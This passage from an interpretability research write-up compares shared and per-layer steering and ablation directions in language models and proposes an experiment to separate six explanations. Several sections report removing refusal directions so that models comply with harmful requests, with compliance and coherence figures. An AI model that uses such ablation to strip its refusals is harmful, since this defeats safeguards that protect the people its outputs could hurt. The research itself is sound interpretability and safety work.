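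The choice of layers to steer can also favour one method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layers by testing difference-in-means directions, and acknowledges that this gave difference-in-means a mild advantage over the other methods it compared.

### Layers where the concept has not formed

An early layer may not yet represent whether a request is harmful. The difference in means at that layer would then reflect mostly wording and noise, and steering with it would disturb the model for no benefit. If this explains the gap, separate directions should do as well as a shared one once the early layers are left alone.

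*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Jayadev Billa, April 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on when concepts become steerable. Billa used prompts with a single correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of", and applied the logit lens at each layer to measure how often that token ranked first. In Gemma-2-2B, the correct token never ranked first in layers 0 to 15 for any of five kinds of prompt, but the rate rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. In all four transformers in the main comparison, the rate was zero for the first 70–80% of the model's depth.

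Billa then added difference-in-means vectors at each layer. Steering had larger effects at layers where the logit lens was more often right, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 for the five kinds of prompt in Gemma. Both rise with depth, but the correlation was still 0.51 after controlling for depth. A vector meant to replace London with Paris made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris" when added at layer 22, but had no effect at layer 13.

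But a linear classifier could tell the target answers from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering did nothing, so the activations in early layers weren't just noise. The classifier may have recognized words in the prompt rather than the answer. Either way, early layers can contain a clear difference that is no use for steering, and collecting more prompts would not make it useful.

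A direction from an early layer can also work even when it differs from directions found with other data. In Gemma-3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues found that vectors from two datasets pointed in similar directions, while a vector from a third dataset, taken from an early layer, pointed in a different one. The early vector still worked on one of the other two datasets.

The logit lens can miss concepts that the vocabulary doesn't express. Hundia and colleagues point out that it needs a known correct token, which behaviours such as sycophancy don't have. For refusal, 70–80% of the depth is too late, since the best direction came from the first 70% of the layers in 12 of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied. The lens can also overestimate how well steering will work. For odd and even numbers, it gave the right answer on 27% of Gemma's prompts, but steering had almost no effect because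 the vector did not point toward the word "odd".

For such behaviours, a better sign that a concept has formed is how well the two sets of examples separate along the layer's own difference-in-means direction. Hundia and colleagues use a measure that Braun and colleagues had introduced:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%. For free text, the top three gave 90–100%, depending on which tokens the vectors came from.

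Good separation is a less reliable guide for choosing a direction to ablate. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was the least effective one to remove. With it removed, harmful requests succeeded only 2.9% to 23.7% of the time, depending on the model.

The evidence that refusal forms late is mixed. *Selective Steering* reports that harmful and harmless prompts overlap in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B and separate in the middle ones. But it measured this along a shared direction, so the early overlap could come from drift. Vu and Nguyen found separation along each layer's own direction.

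### Removing more than one dimension

Ablating 32 separate directions can remove up to 32 dimensions from the residual stream, and some of those may carry other information. If this explains the difference, separate directions should harm fluency and unrelated abilities more than a shared direction that changes the behaviour by the same amount.

The number of dimensions is probably not the main problem, because 32 is less than 1% of a stream of width 4,096. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed 256 random directions, a third of the layer's width, from one layer of a small Pythia model. Performance dropped by only about 2% on a task about odd and even counts, but by 42% on a bracket-matching task. Removing even 50 random directions from the Llama model tested in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* left the refusal rate almost unchanged, at 95%.

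Removing directions estimated from prompts may do more damage than removing random ones, because the model is more likely to be using them. In the forum study of seven models, the author removed several layers' refusal directions at once from Llama-3.2-1B and tested the edited model on 500 harmful requests. A language model judged the responses for compliance and coherence.

| Directions removed | Compliance | Coherence |
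|---|---|---|
| Best single direction | 25% | 95% |
| Three | 37% | 94% |
| Five | 30% | 92% |
| Fifteen | 33% | 82% |

Removing more than three directions made the text less coherent without increasing compliance. The test removed all fifteen dimensions from every layer, whereas ordinary layer-specific ablation removes only each layer's own direction.

Removing extra dimensions can also help if a behaviour depends on more than one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and an ablation left other components of refusal in place. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) cites a method that removes several directions per layer and reportedly changes the model less for the same drop in refusals.

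In the replication, the model was more likely to begin with a refusal when it lost the separate directions. Damage alone would not obviously explain this.

### Stopping later layers from restoring the signal

Later layers can write a removed component back into the residual stream. Jalal-Kamali gives this as the reason for ablating one direction at every layer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* removes its direction at three points in each layer, so that neither attention nor the MLP can restore it.

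Separate directions give weaker protection against later layers restoring an ablated signal. If the ablation at layer 12 removes direction u, layer 15 can write along u again, and the ablations from then on remove only the part that overlaps with their own directions. Later layers that read along u still receive the rest, which grows as the directions drift further from u.

This restoration is clear in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed a single concept's direction during the second loop only, and all 42 answers survived because later loops rebuilt the concept. When the removal was not limited to one loop, only 71% survived. Removing a ten-dimensional subspace in the second loop alone left 6 of the 42 answers, so the later loops could not rebuild everything.

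Ordinary transformers also compensate for ablations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 32-layer model and measured how the direct effects of later layers on the output changed. Compensation was strongest after ablating layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in those changes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons often accounted for most of an MLP layer's compensation.

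A shared direction blocks compensation only along that direction. Ahmad and colleagues studied later neurons that directly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". These neurons can therefore change the answer without rebuilding the original signal.

If write-back explains the gap, a shared direction should work better than separate ones when people remove directions, but not when they add them. Separate directions should also work as well as the shared one if each stays removed at all later layers. This second test removes more dimensions from the late layers, so it needs a control that removes the same number of random dimensions there.

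### Different total strength

A shared vector builds up more across layers than different vectors do, so equal strength settings don't make the comparison fair. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* set its range of strengths by steering a group of middle layers until the largest values broke the output, then used the same range for single layers and for all layers together.

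Steering strength also has a large effect on damage. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Billa found a rank correlation of 0.96 between a steering vector's length and how much it changed predictions on unrelated prompts. A method that steers more weakly can therefore look more precise than it is.

Ablation can vary in strength too, if one removes only a fraction s of the component:

h becomes h − s(h·u)u

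*Centered Ablation* checked some more complex directions that seemed to break the model less often than difference-in-means. Plain difference-in-means with s = 0.5 did just as well, so the complex directions' apparent advantage came from weaker removal.

If strength explains the gap between shared and separate directions, the gap should disappear when both methods damage the model equally. A graph of the change in behaviour against the damage would then show the same curve for both methods.

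### An experiment to separate the explanations

The experiment needs a behaviour that leaves room for improvement, such as the clarifying questions that Jalal-Kamali studied. It should test both adding and removing directions, because write-back applies only to removal. There would be six versions:

| Version | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Borrowed | The direction of one layer, chosen on validation prompts |
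| Averaged | The mean of all the layers' unit directions |
| Trained shared | One direction, trained while it acts at every layer |
| Separate | Each layer's own difference-in-means direction |
| Separate, after formation | The same, but only at layers where d′ exceeds a threshold |
| Jointly trained | A direction for each layer, all trained together |

The threshold for d′ should be set on the training prompts and then stay fixed. The shared directions should also be applied only at the layers it selects, since otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the choice of direction with that of the choice of layers.

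Giving each version the same number of validation runs would match selection effort. Hundia and colleagues used 110 runs for each behaviour and model, one for each combination of layer and strength. The borrowed version could use its runs the same way, while the separate version could use them to test different strengths for different groups of layers. Comparing the borrowed version with one that borrows its direction from a randomly chosen layer would show how much selection contributes.

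For additions, strength could initially be set as a percentage of the stream's typical length at each layer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried 4%, 8% and 12% at six layers, and kept the setting with the largest effect among those that lowered accuracy on an unrelated test by no more than 5 points. A similar limit would make it possible to compare shared and separate directions at equal damage. For ablations, the fraction s could be varied instead.

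The experiment could use 8, 32, 128 and 512 training prompts of each kind, with several random samples of each size. Training for the two trained versions should stop when they no longer improve on a separate set of prompts. In *Centered Ablation*, an ablation direction trained without this safeguard kept improving on its training prompts while getting worse on new ones.

The final tests would use new prompts from the same source, then the same prompts under a different system message, and then prompts from another dataset. Distinguishing success rates of 80% and 90% takes about 200 prompts per version at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Several answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* resamples whole questions when it calculates margins of error.

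Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Regularization | Averaged and trained shared directions win with few training prompts, especially on shifted prompts, and their lead shrinks as prompts are added |
| Selection | The borrowed direction wins, but a randomly borrowed one and the average do not, and equal tuning closes the gap |
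| Late formation | Separate directions catch up when they skip the early layers, even with few prompts |
| Collateral damage | Shared and separate directions change the behaviour equally, but separate ones harm other abilities more |
| Write-back | Shared directions win only for ablation, and separate ones catch up if each stays removed at later layers |
| Unequal strength | The gap disappears at equal damage, whatever the number of prompts |

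Comparing the two trained versions is the clearest test of regularization. Joint training can produce the same direction at every layer, so with thorough training it should fit the training prompts at least as well as the trained shared direction does. If it also does better on new prompts, sharing is not helping as regularization. If it does better on the training prompts but worse on new ones, the extra freedom has led to overfitting.

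Late formation of the concept could be mistaken for regularization, because the early layers' directions may be both noisy and useless. More training prompts should reduce the noise but would not make the concept steerable in layers where it has not yet formed. So if separate directions still do worse than a shared one with 512 prompts, but match it when the early layers are left out, late formation is the better explanation. In that case, an average over only the later layers should also work better than an average over all of them.
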